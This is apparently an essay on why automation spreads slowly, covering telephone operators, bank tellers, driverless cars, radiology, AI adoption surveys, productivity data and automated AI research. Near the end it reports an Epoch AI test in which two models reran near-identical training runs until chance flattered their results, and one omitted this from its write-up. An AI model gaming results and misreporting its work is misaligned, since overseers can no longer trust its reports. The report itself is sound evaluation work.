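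The result is much more sensitive to the chatbot's estimates than to σ. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth if the automation rate is halved, but machines' lead would then be only 0.1 points a year, so the loss can be only about 3 per cent of the total. The lower bound would then be almost uninformative about the importance of automation. In January, when they used a σ of 0.5, halving the rate reduced the loss from 134 to 45 per cent.

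Estimates for single industries are lower. Stopping automation in 1987 would have eliminated at least half of later TFP growth in retail, software and motor vehicles, and a fifth in computer manufacturing. These estimates cover only thirty years, so losses have less time to build up. In a February talk, Jones and Tonetti attributed around half of past growth to automation.

Whatever automation's exact contribution, the growth came before the last tasks were automated, while people were still doing between two-thirds and one-fifth of the work. Income per person grew at an ordinary rate of about 2 per cent a year, so partial automation can sustain growth, but the record contains no example of it making growth very fast.

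### Telephone operators

Individual occupations show more clearly why some tasks stay with people. Telephone operators originally connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces how long the American telephone company AT&T took to mechanise this task. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T opened its first dial service in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978.

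Improving the machine took up part of the first thirty years. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found no real savings and no better service than operators provided. The company also had to change almost everything connected to the switchboard. Operators timed calls for billing, looked up numbers and helped confused callers, so AT&T had to find another way to do each of those jobs. Customers had to learn to dial. They were used to asking for an exchange by name, and they could not dial a name until AT&T printed letters beside the digits.

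Over the next sixty years, the pace at which dial service replaced manual switching depended mostly on cost. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about two million for 2,000 subscribers and about a billion for 45,000. Manual switching therefore became very expensive in big cities but remained cheap in small towns. By 1940 dial service had reached 60 per cent of the Bell System, AT&T's network, and its spread closely followed city size.

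| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| Below 500 | 7% |

Catalina had about 2,000 residents when its exchange closed. Machines had been able to do the operators' main task for decades, but replacing the operators was hardly worth the money. AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which might have weakened its incentive to cut costs, but state-owned telephone services had similar delays. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

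Most of the benefit of automatic switching came long before manual switching ended. The big cities, where manual switching was close to breaking down, had largely automated by 1940. The island exchange that stayed manual until 1978 was a remaining task, but it didn't delay anyone else's calls, so it was hardly a weak link in the growth models' sense.

Operators lasted even longer, because they also handled long-distance, information and emergency calls. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent when a city switched to dial. But growth in calls created new work for those who remained. Daugherty counts 235,000 female operators in 1930, and *Remember When, Chattanooga?* in the Chattanooga Times Free Press cites an official peak of about 420,000 for all operators, in the 1970s. The two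 counts cover different groups, but employment clearly peaked long after machines had taken over most local switching.

Forecasters misjudged in both directions how long telephone operators' remaining tasks would last. In 1940 a congressional hearing heard that telephone service would be completely mechanised within a few years. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker listed ten kinds of call that no machine seemed likely to handle completely in the foreseeable future, including credit-card, conference and person-to-person calls. Conversable Economist's *Telephone Switchboard Operators Rise and Fall* (2020) quotes her conclusion that the decline in operators might be nearing its end. There are now about 4,000 operators, 99 per cent below the peak.

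Machines took over some of the calls on Baker's list, and others became unnecessary. In a person-to-person call, the operator found a particular person before the charge began, but few people need this service now that almost everyone carries a phone. People still answer emergency calls, but under a different job title. The last hard tasks in a job can therefore go away even if machines never learn to do all of them.

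The models that let displaced workers move freely to other tasks fit young women entering the workforce much better than the operators who lost their jobs. Later generations of young women were just as likely to have jobs after a city switched to dial, often as typists, secretaries or food-service workers. Women who were already operators at the time of the switch were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid ones.

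### Occupations that disappeared

Whole occupations rarely disappear through automation. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, followed the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census up to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, disappeared largely because of automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* adds that 32 others (such as boarding-house keepers) vanished because demand for them fell, and five (such as telegraph operators) because their technology became obsolete.

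Elevator operators in the United States kept their jobs partly because passengers were uncomfortable riding without them. The automatic elevator dates from 1900, but this discomfort lasted about another fifty years. Neither a lack of capable machines nor a task that was still hard to automate explains most of that delay.

Bessen's count is weak evidence that human work is safe. An occupation counts as surviving even if nearly all its workers are gone, as happened with telephone operators. Occupations survive in the count mainly because each contains many tasks and a few workers are enough to keep it in the census.

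Forecasts of complete automation have done poorly. In 2013 a group that included machine-learning researchers judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, among them accountants, loan officers and couriers. Bessen points out that three years later technology had not fully automated any of them. Either the group had overlooked some of the tasks or employers had reasons not to use the machines.

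Automation can bring large benefits while the occupation it affects is still growing. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. The remaining 2 per cent still limited what each weaver could produce, but an hour of weaving yielded fifty times as much cloth as before. Demand for cloth grew even faster than output per hour, so the number of weavers rose.

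### Bank tellers

Bank tellers long seemed a similar case. Cash machines first appeared in American banks in 1969 and became common in the 1990s. They took over much of the tellers' work with cash, yet Bessen found that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2 per cent a year after 2000, faster than the labour force. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made it cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. The tellers dealt with customers whose business a cash machine couldn't handle.

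The growth did not last. Federal statistics show roughly 550,000 tellers in 2010 and 350,000 in 2023, a fall of more than a third. These figures count jobs and Bessen's count hours, but that difference is too small to explain the reversal. The most likely cause is that customers moved to online and mobile banking and banks closed branches. Fewer people came to the counter, so banks could cut teller jobs without automating the rest of the work done there.

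Demand first protected tellers' jobs and then eliminated many of them. The benefits of automation did not depend on those job losses, since customers could withdraw cash at any hour decades before teller employment began to fall. An economist studying the job in 2010 would have found forty years of evidence that tellers and cash machines were complements, and little warning of the decline in employment that followed.

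### Driverless cars

Hard tasks explain much more of the delay with driverless cars. In 1995 a van built at Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98 per cent of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the throttle and brakes. Ten years later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race with nobody on board. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo. Waymo first opened a service without drivers to the general public in October 2020, only in part of the Phoenix area.

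The van's failures were scattered, like the errors that force an insurer to check every claim. It needed help steering for only about fifty miles of the trip, but a person had to sit behind the wheel the whole way, so automating 98 per cent of the steering saved no labour. In weaving, though, the 2 per cent left to people was a separate part of the work, and one weaver could do it for many looms.

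Waymo avoided this problem by choosing where its cars drive. A company can map a city, test its cars there and remove the driver from every trip within the area, even if the cars would fail elsewhere. Remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. Driving in Phoenix then becomes a separate task from driving through a mountain snowstorm, so the company can automate it without waiting for cars that can handle the snowstorm.

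By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, by the company's own analysis, its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

Rare situations still cause trouble. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Later that month it issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

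A large fleet encounters such situations all the time. Suppose a confusing road closure occurs once in every 100,000 miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter one about every eight years. A fleet that gives half a million rides a week, averaging five miles each, would encounter 25 a week. Each car may handle them as well as most people would, but all the cars run the same software, so regulators can reasonably treat one car's mistake as a defect in the whole fleet.

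The delay therefore came first from hard tasks, which took about twenty-five years to overcome even in favourable places. Law can now cause delay too, since a state can close its freeways to driverless cars that are safer on average than human drivers. But the cars did fail on freeways, so the legal obstacle is partly a response to tasks they still can't do reliably.

Passengers began to benefit before every task was automated, and city rides continued while freeway rides were suspended. The effect on the wider economy is still tiny. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so all of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 total less than 0.01 per cent of one year's driving. To save a lot of labour, driverless cars and lorries would have to work in far more places, including on freeways.

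### Radiologists

Radiology looked easier to automate, because scans are digital and software can compare its answers with known diagnoses. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would clearly outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, the occupation had not started to disappear. Deena Mousa reports in *The Algorithm Will See You Now* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015.

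Mousa gives several reasons. Software that did well on test images often did worse in hospitals, where scanners and patients vary. Regulators and insurers were reluctant to approve or pay for systems that worked without a doctor. One study of three hospitals also found that radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time reading images, and the rest on work such as supervising scans and talking to other doctors and patients.

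The best evidence on what partial automation can achieve comes from a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual. In the other, AI estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest risk.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, though this could be due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent.

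The 44 per cent cut is close to the most AI can save while a radiologist still reads every scan. Two readings per woman make 200 for every 100 women, and the cut leaves 112. To go below 100, hospitals would have to let AI clear some scans alone. That could save more reading time than the first cut did, but it raises legal and liability questions that are avoided when a radiologist also reads each scan.

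Even a large cut in the time radiologists spend reading images has a limited effect on employment. If reading takes 36 per cent of their time and AI cuts that by 44 per cent, it frees about 16 per cent of their working day. Demand growth of 3 per cent a year would absorb that saving in about six years. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different countries and kinds of radiology, but it shows how rising demand can hide a substantial gain from AI.

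The delay in radiology has several causes, not a single hard task. AI was less reliable in hospitals than in tests, the law favoured a human reader, and demand for scans kept growing. Patients in the Swedish trial benefited even though a person still read every scan. Doctors found more of their cancers early and spent less time doing so.

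## Why do people keep tasks that machines can already do?

American elevator operators kept their jobs for about fifty years after the invention of the automatic elevator, and Santa Catalina Island kept its switchboard operators long after machines could replace them. Employment statistics don't distinguish such tasks from tasks that machines can't do, which stay with people until AI gets better. People can keep a task that machines can already do however good AI becomes, or lose it without any further progress in AI, for example when software gets cheaper, a law changes or a competitor shows that automation works.

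### The cost of fitting AI to a firm

Before AI can do a task at a firm, someone has to connect it to the firm's files and software, test it on real cases and train the staff. This costs about the same whether the firm does the task once a day or ten thousand times.

Suppose it costs $60,000 to set up AI to process invoices and almost nothing to run it. A company that spends $500,000 a year on this work recovers the money in about six weeks. A small firm where one employee, paid $50,000 a year, spends a fifth of their time on invoices needs six years to recover it, by which time the software may be out of date.

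Martin Fleming and colleagues described this as AI's "last mile" problem in 2024. In the same year, Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied it in computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. They estimated that American firms could profitably have automated only 23 per cent of the visual tasks such systems could do, measured by the pay for those tasks.

That percentage now affects forecasts for the whole economy. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, calculates the long-run gain in TFP as

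gain = share of GDP exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of income from those tasks

Arnon puts the share of today's GDP exposed to AI at 40 per cent and assumes that 23 per cent of exposed tasks are worth automating, so AI affects just under 10 per cent of GDP. The assumed saving in labour costs starts at 25 per cent and rises to 40 per cent over several decades. Arnon projects that AI will raise TFP by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. With these starting values, the gain would be more than four times as large if every exposed task were worth automating.

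For written work, 23 per cent is probably too low. A firm usually had to train a vision system for each task, whereas a language model can draft a letter or summarise a contract without extra training. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, finds that the largest firms use AI most, as fixed costs would predict. The smallest firms use it more than their size would suggest, perhaps because a sole trader can use a chatbot with little setup.

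The larger costs come from making AI work inside a firm's own systems, which few firms have done extensively. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57 per cent of the firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Production, distribution and sourcing are among the functions where firms use it least often.

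### Context, checking and liability

A lawyer drafting a contract may remember from last week's call that the client will never accept arbitration. AI can draft the contract too, but only if someone tells it about the call. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) describes an argument by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu that most jobs are bundles of tasks that have to stay together.

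Such bundles could protect a lot of work from automation. Arnon estimates that AI could do all of the work in only about 1 per cent of American jobs, but 90 to 99 per cent of it in more than a quarter. If the last few per cent of the work supplies the context for the rest, an employer can't easily separate the two.

Giving AI the context it lacks is partly an adoption problem and partly a hard task. A firm can record its calls and organise its files, which takes money and effort but doesn't require better AI. It is much harder to pass on knowledge that employees have never put into words, such as which customers' complaints to take seriously.

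Someone also has to check the AI's work. Frey (2026) calls this a "verification tax" in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*. The gain from AI is the time saved on a draft minus the time spent checking it. If a lawyer needs five hours to write a brief and two to check one written by AI, AI can at most multiply the lawyer's output by 2.5, even if the drafts are instant and nearly perfect.

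Frey contrasts two experiments. In customer support, where answers are easy to judge, an AI assistant made staff about 14 per cent more productive. Experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 per cent longer with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting and correcting. The second experiment used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what programmers can do with AI now.

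Liability is a more durable obstacle because it doesn't depend on how often AI is wrong. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with fabricated citations that opposing lawyers caught. Frey also mentions a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text using traditional legal research. While that rule stands, better AI will not eliminate the hours lawyers spend checking.

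### Work that law and custom reserve for people

Licensing laws allow only qualified people to prescribe most drugs, represent clients in court or approve the structure of a building. Often the law requires only that a licensed person take responsibility, so one engineer can approve many more buildings if AI does nearly all the calculations. A rule limits output much more when it fixes the amount of human labour, as American aviation rules do by requiring at least two pilots on an airline flight.

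Such rules can last for decades. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and kept the ban for more than seventy-five years. Drivers had to wait for an attendant, but the ban is not a plausible cause of slow economic growth.

Customers may also prefer that a person do the task. Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, yet people still follow human championships because they want to watch people compete. Other preferences are weaker: elevator passengers got used to riding without an operator, and a customer who prefers a human accountant may reconsider when software costs a tenth as much. The preference is most likely to last where the person is part of what the customer is buying, as in sport, live music and some kinds of care.

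A society can also decide to keep certain work human. Korinek and Suh suggest some of the work of judges and priests as examples. AI could research the law and draft a ruling, but many people would accept the ruling only from a judge who holds office under the law and answers for it. Similarly, a priest's authority to give a sacrament comes from ordination.

Whether reserved work slows growth depends on how much other work has to wait for it. If AI made lawsuits much cheaper to file, businesses could wait years for a human judge. But a judge who decides 500 cases a year and spends three-quarters of the time on research and drafting could decide 2,000 if AI took over that part. Priests could keep doing all of their present work forever with almost no effect on growth, because hardly any other industry depends on it.

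### How adoption adds to the delay

Even without these barriers, a technology spreads from firm to firm along an adoption S-curve. Each task has its own curve, which starts only when machines can do that task.

In the next table, the share of work that machines can do rises from 10 to 90 per cent between years 5 and 15. Firms take ten years on average to hand over a task once a machine can do it. These waits vary as much as the dates on which tasks become feasible, and both follow a bell curve. The wait doesn't depend on how hard the task is.

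| Share of all work | Machines can do it | Machines do it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Year 5 | Year 13 |
| 50% | Year 10 | Year 20 |
| 90% | Year 15 | Year 27 |
| 99% | Year 19 | Year 33 |

Machines reach the point of doing half of all work ten years after they become able to do half. The gap between ability and use grows from eight years at the start to fourteen at the end, because the last work to be automated tends to be hard work at firms that are slow to adopt the technology. In year 20 people still do half of all work, although machines could do more than 99 per cent of it. An economist who looked only at employment might wrongly conclude that the half people still do is too hard for machines.

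Arnon compares AI with personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Each reached 40 to 50 per cent of workers by the end of its first decade, then spread much more slowly. Generative AI is spreading faster, at least by the loosest measure. In Gallup's August 2026 survey, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year.

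### How much firms and workers use AI

A quarter of American business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau data that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported in December. The share is above 60 per cent in computing and publishing. Use is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, not only in producing goods or services (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), so older figures aren't comparable.

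Other surveys give much higher numbers because they count differently. For late 2025, Allen reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI at work, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at a firm that used AI. These figures can all be right because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of all firms but employ only 27 per cent of workers, while the largest 1 per cent or so employ more than half.

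How often employees use AI matters more for output. The next table shows the share of them who use it at work. The latest row comes from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the others come from Andy Kemp's reports for Gallup, *AI Use at Work Rises* (2025), *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026) and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026).

| Quarter | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
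|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Occasional use of AI is levelling off, but daily use has doubled in fifteen months. If daily use followed a logistic curve at that pace, half of employees would use AI daily by about spring 2029 and 90 per cent by late 2032. The second date is doubtful, because the curve assumes that everyone will eventually have a daily use for AI. Daily use is 44 per cent in technology but only 8 to 17 per cent in seven of the ten industries that Gallup tracks.

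Most firms that use AI also automate little with it. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 per cent of these firms use it only to help people with tasks. Among those that had replaced tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number. About nine in ten firms didn't respond to the survey, so these percentages are less certain than the sample of 117,000 businesses might suggest.

### Does the delay show in productivity?

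With so little intensive use of AI, its effect on national productivity should still be small. Suppose the 16 per cent of employees who use AI daily do a quarter of their work with it and save 25 per cent of the labour on that work. Output per hour across the economy would then be about 1 per cent higher, a gain of roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year since ChatGPT appeared.

The newest figures are much stronger than that. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But the first estimate was 3.6 per cent, and the revision of 1.3 percentage points was about five times the yearly effect in the example. Growth over the year was 2.4 per cent.

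Longer averages are more informative. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) reports that output per hour grew 2.5 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2005 and 2022 and 3.3 per cent during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004.

Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment, and AI has brought enormous spending on data centres. Total factor productivity (TFP) excludes the effect of additional equipment, and its growth looks weaker. Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* (2026) reports that official TFP growth fell from 1.5 per cent in 2024 to 0.8 per cent in 2025. Poleg's *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted*, with data up to June 2026, finds no sustained acceleration in a series that also removes the effect of working people and machines harder.

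Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI has had little effect on productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI's spread. They did most of their analysis by June, before the strong third quarter. Immigration may also distort the figures. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) notes that official benchmark data omit unauthorised immigrants who are still working, and leaving out their hours would make output per hour look too high.

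The best sign of an AI effect comes from the information sector, where productivity has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). An early effect should appear there because the sector is among the heaviest users of AI. But Carollo and colleagues point out that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Some of the gain may come from selling AI instead of using it.

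A boom could still come later. According to Fortune (2026), heavy spending on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s also failed to raise productivity at first, and the gains came afterwards.

### Does it show in jobs?

Layoffs are very low. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the four-week average of new unemployment claims was the lowest on record in November. American companies have blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs since May 2023, or about 5,000 a month, while employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month for all reasons.

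Hiring is weaker, and payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000. A hiring slowdown affects young people first because they don't already have jobs. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19 per cent below a comparison level. Unemployment is also higher among young technology workers than among technology workers in general.

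This is the strongest evidence that AI already affects employment, though other causes could contribute. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and many of the most exposed jobs are in those firms. Even if AI caused the whole decline, the number of workers affected is too small to change national employment much.

Firms may also be postponing job cuts. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. The number of routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. The writer Richard Hanania says managers also keep people for reasons unrelated to output, such as wanting subordinates or someone to share the blame. Those reasons are harder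 to defend when a firm is losing money, so a recession could bring several years of postponed automation at once.

### Slow change or a permanent bottleneck?

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, believes AI can already replace much expert work. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 did in his time. He thinks AI could do 95 per cent of his own junior job there in the 1990s. The other 5 per cent was accompanying his boss, Joseph Stiglitz, on trips. On one trip, Furman had to find him a new tie after Stiglitz spilled something on the one he had.

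On this view, much of the delay in automating expert office work comes from slow adoption. Furman says AI can't take over briefing the president, testifying to Congress or building coalitions. He based his estimate on experience, not a trial, and many former colleagues disagreed with him. In Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work, no model met the standard expected of an employee, which also counts against his estimate.

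Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects a long period of adaptation. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because jobs and organisations have to change first. He compares work to a sandwich in which the meat (the core tasks) shrinks while the bun (supervision and checking) grows. This resembles Furman's smaller council, except that Narayanan expects the work around the core to expand.

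Frey is more pessimistic and doubts that AI will raise productivity even as much as the computer boom did. He thinks checking will remain scarce until firms and courts develop audit trails and clear standards of care. He and Furman disagree mainly about whether AI will need less checking as it improves. Furman thinks complaints about invented facts barely apply to current AI agents. He is probably right about analysis that a senior economist can judge quickly, but Frey's argument is stronger where an error can stay hidden for years or the law requires a human check.

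Both worry about how junior staff will learn. If firms stop hiring 22-year-olds because AI does their work, they may have too few experienced people to check AI's work fifteen years later. Fast adoption now could create a real bottleneck later, unless AI can do the checking by then.

### Telling hard tasks from slow adoption

Each cause of delay should leave different evidence.

| Why people still do the task | What should happen |
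|---|---|
| AI can't do it | Even the heaviest users of AI keep people on it, and its share of spending and pay rises |
| Firms are slow to adopt | Similar firms differ widely in AI use and output per worker |
| The law requires a person | Automation starts soon after the rule changes, or in places without it |
| Customers prefer a person | Customers pay extra for a person when a machine is also available |

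When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, spending shifts towards whatever stays scarce. If hard human tasks already limited the whole economy, labour's share of income should therefore be rising. But it was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. After inflation, hourly pay grew by only 0.7 per cent over the year, much less than output per hour.

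This counts against a general bottleneck in human labour today, but labour's share of income is a crude measure. It also falls when profits rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and shortages in a few occupations would barely affect it. Pay in individual occupations is a better guide, though it can also mislead. Radiologists' pay has risen steeply, as we would expect if their remaining tasks are hard to automate, but licensing and long training also push pay up by limiting the number of radiologists.

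The evidence for slow adoption is more direct. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 50 to 60 per cent of very large firms in the information, finance and professional services sectors use AI. The rest can buy the same models and do broadly similar work, so hard tasks are unlikely to explain why they use no AI. Management also seems to matter. Gallup finds that, in organisations that have adopted AI, employees whose managers actively support it are 1.7 times as likely as other employees to use it frequently.

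Firms that do better commercially also use AI more widely, but that may be because well-run firms adopt new tools sooner. Large differences in productivity between similar firms existed long before AI. To show that slow adoption causes the gap in performance, economists would need to see the gap widen as the first firms adopt AI and narrow as others copy them. The Census survey follows each business for only a year, which is too short to show this, but the Census Bureau could match the answers to later payroll and revenue records.

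## Could AI itself shorten the tail?

Since 1950 machines have taken over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and people did nearly all the research behind those machines. AI can now do part of that research. A single AI system can also learn many kinds of work, firms can rearrange a process to remove a hard task, and better robots could take on physical work. Any of these could automate the remaining tasks faster than the historical record suggests, but they wouldn't all help with the same tasks.

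### Automated research

AI may need to master only one occupation, AI research, because its successors could then work out how to do the others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote a forecast of this kind in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* The forecaster accepts that robotics may take longer and that regulation may slow AI in law and medicine, but expects automated engineers to end up "solving all the remaining bottlenecks".

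In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a growth model in which discoveries in one sector also make research in other sectors more productive. Automating research sets off two feedback loops. Better software can help engineers design better chips, which then run more AI researchers, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. Both loops weaken as ideas get harder to find, but growth becomes explosive if their combined effect is strong enough to outweigh this. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, that happens within six years if AI does all software research and automation in other sectors is only 5 per cent.

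The economist Benjamin Jones was more cautious in 2025, concluding that research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit how much AI can add to the supply of ideas, according to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026). Suppose a new drug takes three years of laboratory and office work and then seven years of trials in patients. If AI did the first part instantly, the drug would still take seven years, and a team that develops one drug after another would finish only 43 per cent more drugs. Running more trials at once would require more doctors and patients.

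These two results conflict less than they seem to. Benjamin Jones's argument applies as long as the hard steps remain difficult to automate. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if task automation advances fast enough.

A stripped-down version with one sector gives an idea of how fast that is. Suppose a fixed number of researchers do the share h of research tasks that machines can't do, and machines do the rest in unlimited amounts. Research input is then proportional to (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)), as in the production function of *GATE*. Let each 1 per cent improvement in AI shrink h by a per cent, and let b be the percentage by which research input has to grow for AI to improve by another 1 per cent without slowing down. Progress accelerates if

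a/(1 − σ) > b

The table converts this into the share of the remaining research tasks that each doubling of AI capability has to remove.

| Extra research needed for 1% better AI (b) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 38% | 29% |
| 2% | 75% | 62% | 50% |
| 3% | 88% | 77% | 65% |

On the curve that Jones and Tonetti fitted to past automation, each doubling of machines' cost-effectiveness removes only about 16 per cent of the remaining tasks. That is too little for an explosion in any case in the table, so this loop leads to one only if AI automates research much faster than machines have automated work in general. If people must always do some step, h stops shrinking and progress eventually slows, as Benjamin Jones argues.

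Research could hit a limit even after AI automates every step. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams doing the same research produce no more than one. Doubling the number of AI researchers helps only if they can divide the work, and some work has to happen in order. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try a change, see what happens and then try the next one. AI training runs also contain long chains of computations, each of which depends on the one before.

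What happens then depends on how quickly the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard models are right. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, the explosion takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automated research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks an explosion is still probable, but hardly anyone has tried to measure which case applies.

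Automated research may also move away from the unusual ideas that the last tasks probably need. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, some automation encourages firms to combine distant ideas. Past a certain point, under some conditions, more automation discourages this, because rivals with the same AI replace each invention so quickly that firms prefer small, safe improvements. The paper also cites a study of scientific publications from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 per cent.

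### How well AI does research today

The best direct test of whether AI can invent something comes from Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models tried to match a training method from a recent human paper they had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after an adjustment for slower training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

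Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until luck made their methods look better. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up, so a person would have to check every result. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still didn't match the paper's result, so inventing the method wasn't the only difficulty.

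In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on more open-ended research. They gave the agents two questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on, and asked those researchers to judge the agents' papers. The agents managed all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. Mint Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the evaluation's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to explain away a surprising result.

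AI does much better when a computer can score the result. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable achieved the best result so far in a contest to train a small image-recognition network on one chip as quickly as possible. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures for its own research, agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models.

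One training method and two research questions are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. But the failures are the kind we would expect from tests of other work. AI is good at research with a clear score but struggles to choose a promising idea or recognise that a result is worthless. If that persists, automated research will first remove tasks with clear scores, and people will keep deciding what to try.

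### Has research already sped up?

AI could speed up research well before it can do all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises what METR found after spending months examining data inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as in the previous year and a half. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

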